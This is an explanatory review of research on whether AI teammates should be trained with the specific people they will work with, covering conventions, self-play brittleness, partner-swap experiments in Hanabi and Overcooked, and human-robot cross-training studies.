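# Should AI teammates be trained alongside the specific humans they will work with?

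## What it means to train an AI with a particular person

In human-AI teaming, also known as human-autonomy teaming, a person and an AI system work on a shared task and each depends on what the other does. Developers can train the AI together with the person it will serve, or train it to work with anyone who might fill that person's role. Co-training is practice in which a particular person and a particular AI work together, before or during the job, and at least one of them changes as a result.

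*US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes an October 2026 military test in which the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave high-level directives to an uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A, whose onboard software interpreted and executed them in real time. Such directives leave a lot open. If a pilot tells the aircraft to cover the left side, the software must decide how far out to fly and when to break off, and the pilot has to guess what it will decide. A hundred flights together might teach the pilot what the aircraft will do next, and teach the software what this pilot means by "cover", which another pilot may use differently.

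Pilots have trusted their lives to machines for decades. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, point out that a pilot sets an autopilot much as one picks a floor in an elevator, because its function is rigid and easy to check. The same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman, because the drone's next move would depend on its own assessment of the situation.

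The Air Force's plans lean toward a drone that any pilot can use. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the service wants at least 500 of these drones by 2032 and plans for F-22 pilots to be the first to control them from the air, followed by pilots of other fighters. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want their operators to be able to hand control of the drones to one another during operations. But in the same article, a general warns that the flow of data is already overwhelming operators. A pilot who can anticipate what a drone will do needs fewer messages from it, which is a reason to train the two together.

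### Who changes

Working together can change the person, the AI, both or neither. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works on collaboration between people and AI and codes each by which side adapts. Each of the four arrangements here is listed with its count from that review, and the wingman examples are illustrations.

| Who changes | What it would look like with the wingman | Works, of 50 |
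|---|---|---|
| The person | The pilot flies repeatedly with an aircraft whose software stays frozen | 12 |
| The AI | The software updates after each flight while the pilot flies as before | 8 |
| Both | The software updates, and the pilot changes tactics in response | 7 |
| Neither | Each trains separately to work with strangers, and they meet on the job | 23 |

Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover the range of mechanisms, so their counts don't represent the field as a whole. Their "neither" group consists of single-shot designs, in which the AI was not necessarily built for strangers. Still, only 11 of the 50 works observed people for more than one episode, and habits between partners take longer than one episode to form.

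Cases where only the AI changes are also less common in practice than in theory, because people adjust to whatever they work with. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training AI agents for partners who adapt back, describes the problem with treating the person as fixed. The AI will change its behaviour to suit the person, the person will change in response, and the two may oscillate or drift without settling.

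Two people who adapt to each other at the same time can keep failing to coordinate, as when a telephone call drops. If both call back, both get a busy signal. Each concludes that waiting would have worked, so next time both wait. Each then concludes that calling would have worked, so the time after that both call. Either person could have solved the problem by sticking with the same choice while the other switched.

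### Mutual predictability

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, list mutual predictability among the basic requirements of joint activity. They reason that people whose tasks depend heavily on one another can plan their own actions only when they can accurately predict what the others will do. Each side must be able to predict the other. A pilot who knows exactly how the aircraft will behave still has a poor teammate if the aircraft cannot anticipate the pilot's turns.

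Klein and colleagues describe two ways human organisations coordinate. Skilled teams rely on shared knowledge and on "idiosyncratic coordination devices" that develop over long experience together. Bureaucracies with high turnover lack the time to build that experience, so they use explicit procedures designed in advance. Co-training resembles the skilled team's approach. The U.S. Air Force is also working on the bureaucratic approach. A photo caption from April 2026 describes its exercises with the YFQ-44A as operator-driven experimentation to develop tactics, techniques and procedures.

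They also warn that making an agent more adaptable may make it less predictable, and that the more a system takes the initiative to adjust to its operator's style, the more reluctant the operator may be to adjust to the system. So an AI that learns about its partner can get better at predicting the partner while becoming harder for the partner to predict. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how fast the AI changes.

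### Convention

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), the standard philosophical account of convention, begins with situations between two people. Two people rowing a boat care little how fast they row, as long as they row in rhythm. When a phone call is cut off, the callers care little who calls back, as long as exactly one of them does. In each case, more than one combination of choices would work, and each person's best choice depends on what the other will choose. Lewis called these situations coordination problems.

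One success can be enough to start a convention, without anyone agreeing to it. If our phone call drops and you happen to call back while I happen to wait, I have a reason to wait the next time, because I expect you to repeat what worked and to expect the same of me.

The formal definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces, concerns a regularity in how members of a group behave in a recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if the following hold, and if it is common knowledge in the group that they hold:

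1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as all but at most one do.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have earned the same preference had people been following it.

The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. The demand for common knowledge is hard to apply to an AI, since it is unclear whether flight software expects or knows anything in Lewis's sense. Philosophers have loosened such mental requirements for reasons unrelated to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tyler Burge's example of an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. Burge holds that convention still governs their speech, because another language would have worked as well whether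 or not they realize it. For human-AI teams, a similarly loose definition is enough, in which a convention is a way of coordinating that works because both sides follow it, where another way would have worked as well.

Lewis also gives an example of how much predictability "well enough to plan around" requires. In one of his payoff tables, two people gain 3 each if both choose a bold option and 1 each if both choose a cautious one. If they choose differently, the bold person loses 26 and the cautious person gets 0. If someone believes their partner will be bold with probability $q$, the bold option has an expected payoff of $3q - 26(1-q)$ and the cautious option $1-q$. The bold option is better only when $q$ exceeds 0.9. At 80% confidence, a sensible person chooses caution and gives up the better outcome. A wingman that predicts its pilot correctly 80% of the time may therefore be of no use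 in the manoeuvres that need it most.

### Why practice produces both

Joint training produces mutual predictability, which sounds good, and private habits, which sound bad, through the same process. Each success gives both sides a reason to repeat what they did, so their behaviour settles and becomes easy to predict. Which behaviour they settle on may be an accident of the first few attempts. Suppose Ana and Ben's calls drop ten times, and each time Ben calls back while Ana waits. The two can then predict each other perfectly, but they could do so just as well if Ana had become the one who calls. If Ben is replaced by Carla, whose old partner also always called back, she and Ana will both wait and neither will call. Two people with no history might have done better, since one of them might have tried calling.

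A person-specific convention is one that a single pair has formed and that other people or AIs do not share. Biswas and colleagues give an exact test for whether two conventions are incompatible. They are incompatible if the pair fails at the task when one partner follows the first convention and the other follows the second. In their experimental kitchen game, two cooks must each contribute an ingredient to one of three recipes without talking. A cook who always makes the lettuce and onion salad and a cook who always makes the tomato and carrot salad are both competent, but they won't complete a recipe together.

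Some of what a pair learns can safely be used with other partners. A pilot who discovers that the aircraft turns slowly at low speed has learned a fact that holds for every pilot. Conventions can also work with new partners if enough people share them. Lewis noticed that a single precedent is ambiguous. If I placed a call that dropped and then I called back, the rule could be "I call back" or "the original caller calls back". Once people have seen many dropped calls with different callers, only the second rule fits them all. Two strangers can follow that rule because it refers to a role instead of a particular person. Practice with many partners tends to distinguish the two rules, which practice with one partner does not.

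A community can also teach its conventions explicitly. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) studies Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited supply of hints. The human games in the study come from an online platform whose players publish and teach a system of conventions. These players infer far more from a hint than its literal content, but a newcomer can learn the system before meeting any of them. So the danger in co-training comes from conventions that stay private to the pair, and a designer could in principle write those down and teach them.

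### Terms for old partners and new ones

An AI is brittle if it performs well with its training partner but much worse with another competent partner. The new partner has to be competent because any team does worse with a bad replacement. Brittleness is common in self-play, which trains an AI by having it play with copies of itself. Cross-play tests for it by pairing agents with partners they were not trained with. Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner from the first meeting. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement but has a little time to adapt to them during the task.

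In research on human teams, a shared mental model is a set of similar expectations among team members about who will do what and when. Lyons and colleagues note that these models can cover the equipment, the task, the members and the ways they interact, and a newcomer can learn the first two from a manual. Team familiarity is how much a team's members have already worked together, while partner exposure is how widely one worker's past experience is spread across different partners. Crew resource management (CRM) trains flight crews in communication, monitoring, challenge and task-sharing skills that they can use with any colleague.

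### Putting a number on the choice

An experiment can settle whether to train an AI with the person it will work with by comparing three average scores. Let D be people's score when they work with the AI trained with them, O their score with an AI trained with someone else, and G their score with an AI trained to work with anyone. Then D minus G is the gain from co-training, and G minus O is the loss when a person works with an AI trained with someone else.

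Suppose the trained partner is present for a share $p$ of the work, and for the rest the person gets an AI trained with somebody else. The co-trained system then averages $pD + (1-p)O$, and it beats the general one when

$$p > \frac{G-O}{D-O}.$$

The formula applies when G lies between O and D. Co-training has no benefit if G is at least as high as D, and being wrong does no harm if O is at least as high as G.

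Take an invented example with D = 80, O = 55 and G = 70. Co-training gains 10 points with the right partner and loses 15 with the wrong one, so it is worthwhile only if the trained partner is present more than 15/25, or 60%, of the time. If joint practice uses resources equivalent to 2.5 points on every mission, the threshold rises to 17.5/25, or 70%. At 10 points per mission, co-training has no net benefit even if the trained partner is always present.

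One pair is not enough to measure these effects, because a low score after a swap might only mean that the replacement pilot was weak. With ten pilots and ten AIs, each trained with one of the pilots, experimenters can test all 100 pairings. The ten original pairs give D and the other ninety give O. Every pilot and every AI counts equally in both averages, so differences in skill largely cancel. The people whose scores give G need as much practice with the general AI as the others had with their own AIs. Otherwise, D minus G will include gains from the person's practice as well as from the AI's training.

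Researchers have to swap the people as well as the AIs, because the people have formed habits too. O pairs a pilot who has one set of habits with an AI that has another, so separating their effects takes two more pairings. In the invented example, pilots with no co-training history might score 62 with an AI trained for someone else, and co-trained pilots might score 66 with the general AI. Against the baseline of 70, the AI's habits alone lower the score by 8 points and the pilots' habits alone lower it by 4. The remaining 3 points of the 15-point loss arise only when both sets of habits are present.

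The extra pairings can reverse a decision. If a squadron keeps the general AI as a spare and switches to it whenever a pilot's own aircraft is unavailable, it gets 66 instead of 55 in those cases. Its break-even point then drops from 60% to about 29% (4/14).

Even in a complete grid, an average of 55 could come from consistently mediocre flights or from good flights with an occasional collision, so for dangerous work D, O and G should also be reported for the failure rate. The three scores also compare ways of training an AI without showing whether the team is worth having. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

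It is also hard to tell from a fall from D to O which habits caused it. Fukushima and Puphal make the same criticism of partner swaps in general, because the lost points show that a convention existed but not what it was or where the players used it. In Hanabi, they could get more detail by comparing how often played cards failed with the exact failure rate predicted from the hints' literal meaning. When they blocked plays in one situation where the AI agents relied heavily on conventions, the score barely changed, because some of the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several of these situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77. If the habits of a human-AI pair can replace one another in the same way, retraining a pilot out of them one at a time could look harmless until the team stops working.

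## How agents trained together come to depend on each other

Most evidence about how joint training affects an AI agent comes from agents trained with other agents. Researchers can repeat that training from many random starting points, then easily test every pairing of agents from different runs. None of the experiments below trained an AI alongside one specific real person, so applying their results to human partners requires further argument.

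The usual training method is reinforcement learning. An agent begins with a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent acts and receives a score, and the learning algorithm then makes the actions that preceded a high score more likely. When two agents train together, both learn from the same score, so the best action for each depends on what the other is doing at that stage of training.

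### How one lever wins

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows the consequences in a small game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive that lever's reward as a team, and otherwise they receive nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1.0 and the tenth has a reward of 0.9.

If one agent pulls lever $j$ with probability $p_j$, and the lever pays $r_j$ when both agents pull it, then pulling it earns the other agent $r_j p_j$ on average. At the start both agents choose at random, so each of the nine full-paying levers is worth 0.1 and the remaining lever is worth 0.09. Suppose luck, in the starting values or the first few rounds, raises both agents' probability of pulling lever 4 to 0.15. Lever 4 is now worth 0.15, while the other full-paying levers are worth about 0.094 each. The algorithm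 therefore makes both agents pull lever 4 more often, which raises its value again, until both always pull it.

Once its partner always pulls lever 4, an agent scores zero by pulling any of the other nine. In a longer game, the agent could see its partner reach for a different lever and follow. But during training its partner never does, so the agent is never rewarded for adapting to other choices and never practices it.

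Over 30 training runs, Hu and colleagues' self-play agents earned 1.0 with the partner they had trained with and failed with agents from other runs. Any of the nine levers is equally likely to win a given run, so agents from two runs match one time in nine and earn about 0.11. Had both taken the odd lever, they would have earned 0.9, because it is the only one that two strangers can single out. Self-play passes over it, since it starts out worth less than the rest. (Other-Play, the method in the paper's title, trains an agent with randomly relabelled versions of its partner and does find it.)

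These numbers give D = 1.0, O = 0.11 and G = 0.9 in the break-even formula from the previous section. Joint training does better in every comparison made with the original pair, but it is worthwhile only if the trained partner is present more than about 89% of the time.

The figure of 0.11 assumes that nothing distinguishes the nine levers. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) formalise this assumption as a class of "label-free" games in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Real levers have positions and colours, and people use such features to coordinate without talking. Hu and colleagues mention the economist Thomas Schelling's puzzle about friends who lose each other in New York and must guess where to meet. Similarly, two people at the levers might both take the leftmost one. An agent cannot rely on such cues unless its training supplies them.

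### The same failure in a kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play, which had already produced programs that beat experts at Go, might not work as well for teamwork. When an agent plans for a perfect opponent, the opponent's mistakes can only help it, but when it plans for a perfect partner, the partner's mistakes can hurt it. In the paper's toy example, the agent playing against an opponent plans for 3 points and gets 7, while the agent working with a partner plans for 8 and gets 1.

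To test this, the researchers built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and serve it for 20 points. For each of five kitchens, the researchers trained one agent by self-play, one within a population of agents, and one with a model of human play. To make that model, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network to copy the moves, a technique called behaviour cloning. They then recruited 60 people online, assigned each person one of the three kinds of agent, and had everyone play in all five kitchens.

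The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Agent type had a significant overall effect (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the human-model agent's lead over each of the others was also significant.

In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. People used both, so the agent would wait for someone to collect soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually moved in a fixed direction for each part of the job, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives a similar example, in which agents trained by self-play settle on one cook bringing onions to the other from the right. If a person brings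 them from the left, the agent faces a situation that never came up in training and may not react sensibly.

More varied practice does not necessarily remove the problem. The agents of 2019 each learned a single kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained self-play agents on a stream of computer-generated kitchens and found that they still developed different habits. When holding an onion just below the right-hand pot in one kitchen, some moved left and others moved up to use the pot. That difference might be harmless, but a second task gives clearer evidence. In it, two players score only by meeting at the same one of two goals, which is close to a lever game with two levers. Agents trained on many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners.

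### Hints that mean different things

In Hanabi, the card game with limited hints described earlier, the team builds five coloured stacks in order for a maximum of 25 points, and a third wrong play ends the game. Self-play has come close to the maximum, with one method averaging 24.61 points, according to *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025).

Such scores are a poor guide to how agents play after their partners are swapped. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) took the ten best agents from separate runs of one algorithm, all of which scored 20 or more when paired with themselves. They did far worse when paired with one another, and some scored close to zero with every new partner. The agents had attached different meanings to the same hints. One used colour hints to mean that the partner's fourth card was safe to discard,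 while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play.

Hu and colleagues measured the drop for a stronger algorithm. Across 12 runs, its agents averaged 23.97 with their usual partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent named a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". When the researchers also trained the agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, the average score with new partners rose to 17.65. The score with usual partners was almost unchanged at 24.09, so testing only those pairs would have missed the improvement.

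Separate runs sometimes converge. Bard and colleagues also trained an agent called Rainbow, which could remember only the last action, and its runs settled on nearly the same strategy, in which naming a rank shows that the newest card is playable. They suspect that the short memory ruled out most conventions and that the runs in effect all started learning from the same point. How arbitrary a pair's habits become therefore depends partly on how many equally good habits the learner can form.

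Adding training partners helps only if the training objective rewards the agent for cooperating with each of them. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent trained with a whole population can raise its average score and still be unable to work with some members.

### Why a new partner fails

A low score after agents swap partners can have several causes, which need different remedies. Some differences between partners are harmless. For example, two cooks may divide the work in the same way but walk to the pot by different routes. Sarkar and colleagues treat such conventions as compatible because exchanging the cooks leaves the score unchanged. Two agents that pull different levers are incompatible if the task requires them to pull the same one.

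An agent can seem incompatible with a new partner when it hasn't seen the situations that partner creates. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) isolates this cause in its Button Game. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd or even always indicates the animal, whichever button the player pressed, so the second player, who has to name the animal, can in principle succeed with anyone. But an agent trained with one partner has seen only the bulbs that partner tends to light, and it fails on the others. An agent trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten of the separately trained partners.

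Gessler and colleagues then checked how much of the Overcooked failure was of this kind. For each kitchen, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more by self-play that began each game from a situation collected in games between different agents. No agent trained with an agent from another run, so agents from separate runs had no chance to develop a shared convention. The last two rows of the table come from new kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe and serving a wrong dish loses points.

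| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: new partner | Wider starts: own partner | Wider starts: new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Hidden recipe, feedback on delivery | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Hidden recipe, costly button reveals it | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |

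In Counter Circuit, training from a wider range of starting points more than doubled agents' scores with new partners. So a good part of the classic evidence for private conventions in Overcooked reflected narrow practice, a possibility Carroll and colleagues raised in 2019 but thought unlikely. But wider practice barely helped in the hidden-recipe kitchens, where agents had invented signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, that partners from other training runs did not understand.

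Narrow practice probably also explains some failures with people. Sarkar and colleagues tested 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, where a self-play agent averaged 2.08 with them, compared with 3.25 for an expert human partner. The researchers also compared people's play with eight conventions that AI agents had learned, and 20 of the 25 most often matched the pure self-play agent's convention. If most people leaned toward that agent's convention and still did badly with it, a clash of conventions cannot fully explain the poor results. No one followed any convention perfectly, so people must often have led the agent into situations it had not practised. One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers observed people's play in games with a different, more flexible agent, which may have influenced how they played.

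### Finding the conventions inside a game

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) defines the measure used in the earlier comparison of predicted and actual failures in Hanabi. The convention gap is the average probability that a played card would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, minus the share of plays that actually failed.

In the worked example, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5. Eight unseen copies fit that description and three would be playable, so the literal failure probability is 5/8. If plays like this failed only a quarter of the time, the gap between the literal probability and the actual failure rate would be 37.5 percentage points.

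They prove that the gap averages zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what was said and seen, and the partner's choice of hint conveys nothing beyond its literal content. If the first two conditions hold, a positive average gap therefore means the choice of hint carried extra information. It does not prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who simply prefers to point at playable cards also produces a positive gap.

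In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal used the gap to find conventions in 425 games between people and in five levels of AI agents. Agents at the first level learn to take their partner's actions literally, and those at each later level learn to read more into them. The gap was 1.6 points at level 1, 21.7 at level 5 and 26.2 for people.

About three-quarters of level 5's gap came from one rule: play a card as soon as the partner names its colour. Based only on the literal meaning of the hints, those plays should have failed 41% of the time, but they failed 0.8% of the time. People had almost exactly the same gap in this situation. The largest difference between people and the agents was in hints about one card that signal the partner to play another, which the players' community teaches as the "finesse". When people played a card that had received no hint, right after a colour hint about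 a different card, the play should have failed 70% of the time by the same literal reading, but it failed 6% of the time. The agents almost never made this play.

A convention hurts performance when the partner does not share it. When paired with a level 1 agent, a level 5 agent still played cards as soon as its partner named their colour, and 13% of those plays failed. The pair averaged 19.3 points, less than the 21.1 averaged by two level 1 agents.

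People seem to make the same mistake. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,035 games people played with three hand-written AI partners. People took similar gambles with all three, and the cards they played had an average literal failure probability of 38 to 41%. But their actual failure rate ranged from 14% to 34%, and it was highest with the agent that chose its hints without reasoning about intent. Two participants made more than half of the plays, but the difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different agents.

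The human records also allow a rough test of how much a pair's own history adds. The gap was 23.6 points for pairs with one game together in the data and 26.6 for pairs with five or more, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. The players may also have played together outside the data. Still, most of the extra meaning in their hints apparently came from the system the whole community learns rather than from anything private to the pair.

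### What copies of human play leave out

Testing with people is slow, so researchers often use a human proxy, a model trained to copy recorded human play. Dizdarević and colleagues built their Hanabi benchmark around such proxies. In the cooking game Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues' proxies sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers had to add a rule that made a stuck proxy move at random. In the two hardest kitchens, the proxies played much worse than the average person.

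Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 human games and examined which conventions it kept. It kept the common rule about colour hints, with a gap of about 60 points in the situation where that rule matters most, but it lost the finesse-like plays entirely. After a colour hint about another card, the gap was 61 points for people and −6 for the clone. Like people, the clone also played newly drawn cards that had received no hint, but it lacked their sense of when to do so, and 95.5% of those plays failed.

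A clone of the level 5 agent, made from the same amount of data, kept most of that agent's pattern. Copying can therefore work, but it loses habits that rarely occur in the recordings. Both clones were too weak to complete games with copies of themselves, so these figures come from games with a level 5 partner. More data might preserve the rare habits. The proxies in Dizdarević and colleagues' benchmark learned from 147,621 games and then had further training, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test them.

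To spare a pilot hundreds of practice flights, a developer could train the AI alongside a model that imitates the pilot. The model would probably have the pilot's everyday habits, but it would be least reliable in rare situations, when a dangerous job may depend most on the pilot and the AI understanding each other.

### From agent partners to human ones

Training with a person should make an AI less prone to failures from narrow practice than training with copies of itself. People make mistakes and vary from one attempt to the next, so the AI meets more situations. This variety would help much less with incompatible signals, since a person can be consistent about what a signal means while being erratic about everything else.

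Carroll and colleagues' simulations come closest to testing this. The researchers split their recordings of people into two halves and built a clone from each. An agent trained with the first clone did much better with the second than self-play agents did, and an agent trained with the second clone itself did better still. The researchers also removed all randomness from the clones and tested agents that used a clone to plan their moves in advance. An agent that used the first clone to plan got stuck in loops when it worked with the second. Both clones came from the same pool of people, so very small differences between partners could cause failure once the partner's behaviour was completely regular.

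People also adapt, which can solve a problem or hide it. In the smallest kitchen, the self-play agent kept trying to take one route to the serving counter even when a person was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear. Carroll and colleagues suspect that such adjustments are why self-play agents did less badly with people than with proxies. If an AI were still learning at that point, the person's adjustment would remove its incentive to change. The joint score would be fine, but the AI would keep its rigid route and get in the next partner's way.

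People may also want something that the score doesn't measure. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so agents trained on the score practise making only onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions collects tomatoes, the agent spoils the soup. Practice with that person would at least expose the AI to making tomato soup, but it would learn to help only if the training rewarded what the person wanted.

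Agents that play well with other agents can still play badly with people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play Hanabi with a self-play agent. The agent averaged 20.99 points with agents from other runs of its own algorithm but 9.15 with the club members, and 85% of its games with them ended early on the third mistake. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with the same people.

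The amount of practice also differs. Bard and colleagues gave each learner 20 billion steps of experience, which would take a person more than 600 years to supply at one move per second. An AI that trains with a particular person will therefore have done most of its learning elsewhere and will already have its own conventions. The sessions with the person can correct the conventions that come up.

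## What happens when a person and a machine practise together

A person cannot play billions of practice rounds, so a machine that trains with people has to learn a lot from each round. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) borrowed a method from human teams, whose members sometimes swap jobs to learn what their teammates need from them.

In the task, a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills each one. There are several good ways to do this. Some people like to place every screw before any drilling starts, while others want each screw drilled before they place the next. The robot therefore has to learn what its partner will do and what its partner wants it to do.

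The robot stores the two kinds of knowledge separately in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of decisions with uncertain results. A state $s$ is an arrangement of the workbench, and an action $a$ is something the robot can do. The transition probability $T(s,a,s')$ is the chance that the bench goes from $s$ to $s'$ when the robot does $a$. Only the person's choices are uncertain here, so $T$ is a prediction of what the person will do. The reward $R(s,a)$ is the value of doing $a$ in state $s$. From $T$ and $R$, the robot calculates the policy with the highest expected total reward.

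Training takes place in a virtual workshop, and each round has three steps:

1. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills. The robot counts what the person does in each state and updates $T$.
2. In the rotation phase, they swap jobs. The robot places screws by drawing from $T$, so it imitates the person as well as it can. Each time the person drills, the robot adds a fixed amount to the reward for that action in that state.
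3. The robot recalculates its policy.

The designer also chooses how much weight to give the robot's initial beliefs, expressed as a number of imaginary past observations. Suppose the robot starts with four, two in which Ana places the next screw during drilling and two in which she waits. If she then places the screw in each of the next three rounds, the robot's estimate that she will do so rises from 50% to 5/7, or 71%. If Carla takes over and always waits, that estimate takes four rounds to fall below 50%. The rewards are also slow to change, since the update only adds to them. The robot keeps the preferences Ana taught it until Carla's demonstrations outweigh hers.

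Nikolaidis and Shah expected this problem. They wrote that rewards and probabilities tuned to one worker are unlikely to suit another, because workers develop their own ways of doing manual tasks. Their solution was to train again with each new person. That is quick when the task involves only three screws, but Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, acknowledge that complex tasks require many rounds, which people can find tedious. They also found that people tend to follow a few dominant strategies even when many would work, so a robot can save time by recognising which type of person it is working with.

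### Measuring the robot's uncertainty

To track whether the robot was getting better at anticipating the person, Nikolaidis and Shah used the entropy rate:

$$H = -\sum_{s}\mu(s)\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\log T(s,\pi(s),s')$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the action the person wants from the robot in state $s$, and $\mu(s)$ is the share of time the task spends in that state. The inner sum is zero if the robot is certain what the person will do next and largest if it considers every possibility equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, a robot that gives Ana a 50% chance of placing the next screw has an uncertainty of 1 bit in that state. The uncertainty falls to 0.86 bits at 71% and 0.47 bits at 90%.

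The entropy rate covers only one side of mutual predictability, since it does not show whether Ana can anticipate the robot. It also depends on the partner, so a robot that is nearly certain about Ana will make confident but wrong predictions about Carla until it has watched her for a while. Entropy rates after cross-training differed significantly between people who had kept to one strategy and people who had switched. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015) discusses using the entropy rate to detect human errors.

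### What cross-training achieved

Each of the 36 participants described how they would like to do the task, and the researchers deliberately started the robot with a different plan. One group then cross-trained with it. The other group placed screws in every round and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, and the robot learned from these ratings using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Finally, everyone did the task with a real industrial robot that used what it had learned.

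| Measure | Cross-trained | Taught by marks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drilling actions on which person and robot agreed | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Time with both moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Time the person waited | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Time the robot waited | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |
| "I trusted Abbie [the robot] to do the right thing at the right time" (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Among the 28 people who did not change their preferred strategy, the robot's uncertainty about the person also fell further with cross-training (p = 0.04).

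The three timings come from only 20 participants, who all wanted to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last one. Among them, cross-training increased the time that the person and robot were both moving by 71%. Nikolaidis and Shah report that it cut the person's waiting time by 41%, but the drop from 10.17 to 7.19 seconds is 29%. Those who did not cross-train waited 41% longer than those who did. Some people waited because they were unsure what the robot would do, and others because it had learned the wrong order, so the waiting times reflect both how well the person predicted the robot and how well the robot learned. Nikolaidis and Shah did not evaluate completion time, because it depended heavily on which strategy people preferred.

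Participants in both groups practised with the robot they later worked with, so the experiment compares two kinds of co-training, and both groups' results are versions of D in the earlier break-even formula. No participant worked with a robot trained by someone else (O) or trained to work with anyone (G), so the study doesn't measure the gain from co-training or the loss after a swap.

It is also unclear how much the role swap itself contributed. People showed the robot which screw to drill during the rotation phase, whereas a "bad" mark indicated only that its choice was wrong. A robot that learned from demonstrations without swapping roles might have done just as well.

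### Swapping the partners

In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020) tested people with agents that other people had trained. A robot arm held a tray with a ball on it. The person tilted the tray along one axis and an AI agent tilted it along the other. They had to roll the ball through a gap and into a hole, which neither could do alone.

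Seven beginners each trained for 80 trials of up to 40 seconds. Each started with a copy of the same lightly trained agent, which updated after every trial. The researchers then froze the agents and had each person play ten trials with their own, ten with each of four agents trained by other people, and ten more with their own. Participants did not know that their own agent was one of those they played with.

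The three people who did best with their own agents also did well with one trained by an expert, a designer of the system. But they did significantly worse with another agent, S1, than with their own. Three other participants did better with S1 than with their own agents. One of them scored poorly with their own agent but matched the best scores in the experiment with someone else's. So D was higher than O for some people and lower for others, depending on which replacement they got.

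To look for an explanation, Shafti and colleagues gave each agent about 1.27 million combinations of ball and tray positions and speeds, and compared the responses. People generally did better with agents that behaved more like their own, as one would expect if each person had grown used to a particular style. But good agents may also resemble one another simply because they are good, and the agents of the three strongest players were the most similar to the expert's.

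The weaker results point to a risk separate from private habits: a beginner can train a bad agent, in which case replacing the agent helps. The agent received a positive reward only when the ball went into the hole, so it could learn little from a person who rarely got it there. In a pilot study with ten people, those who had scored at most once early in training ended up with worse agents.

With seven people, these patterns are suggestive at best. The borrowed agents also had different amounts of training, from 15 trials for three of them to 160 for the expert's. No participant played with an agent trained by another of the seven, which would have been a fairer swap, and the study had no agent trained to work with any partner.

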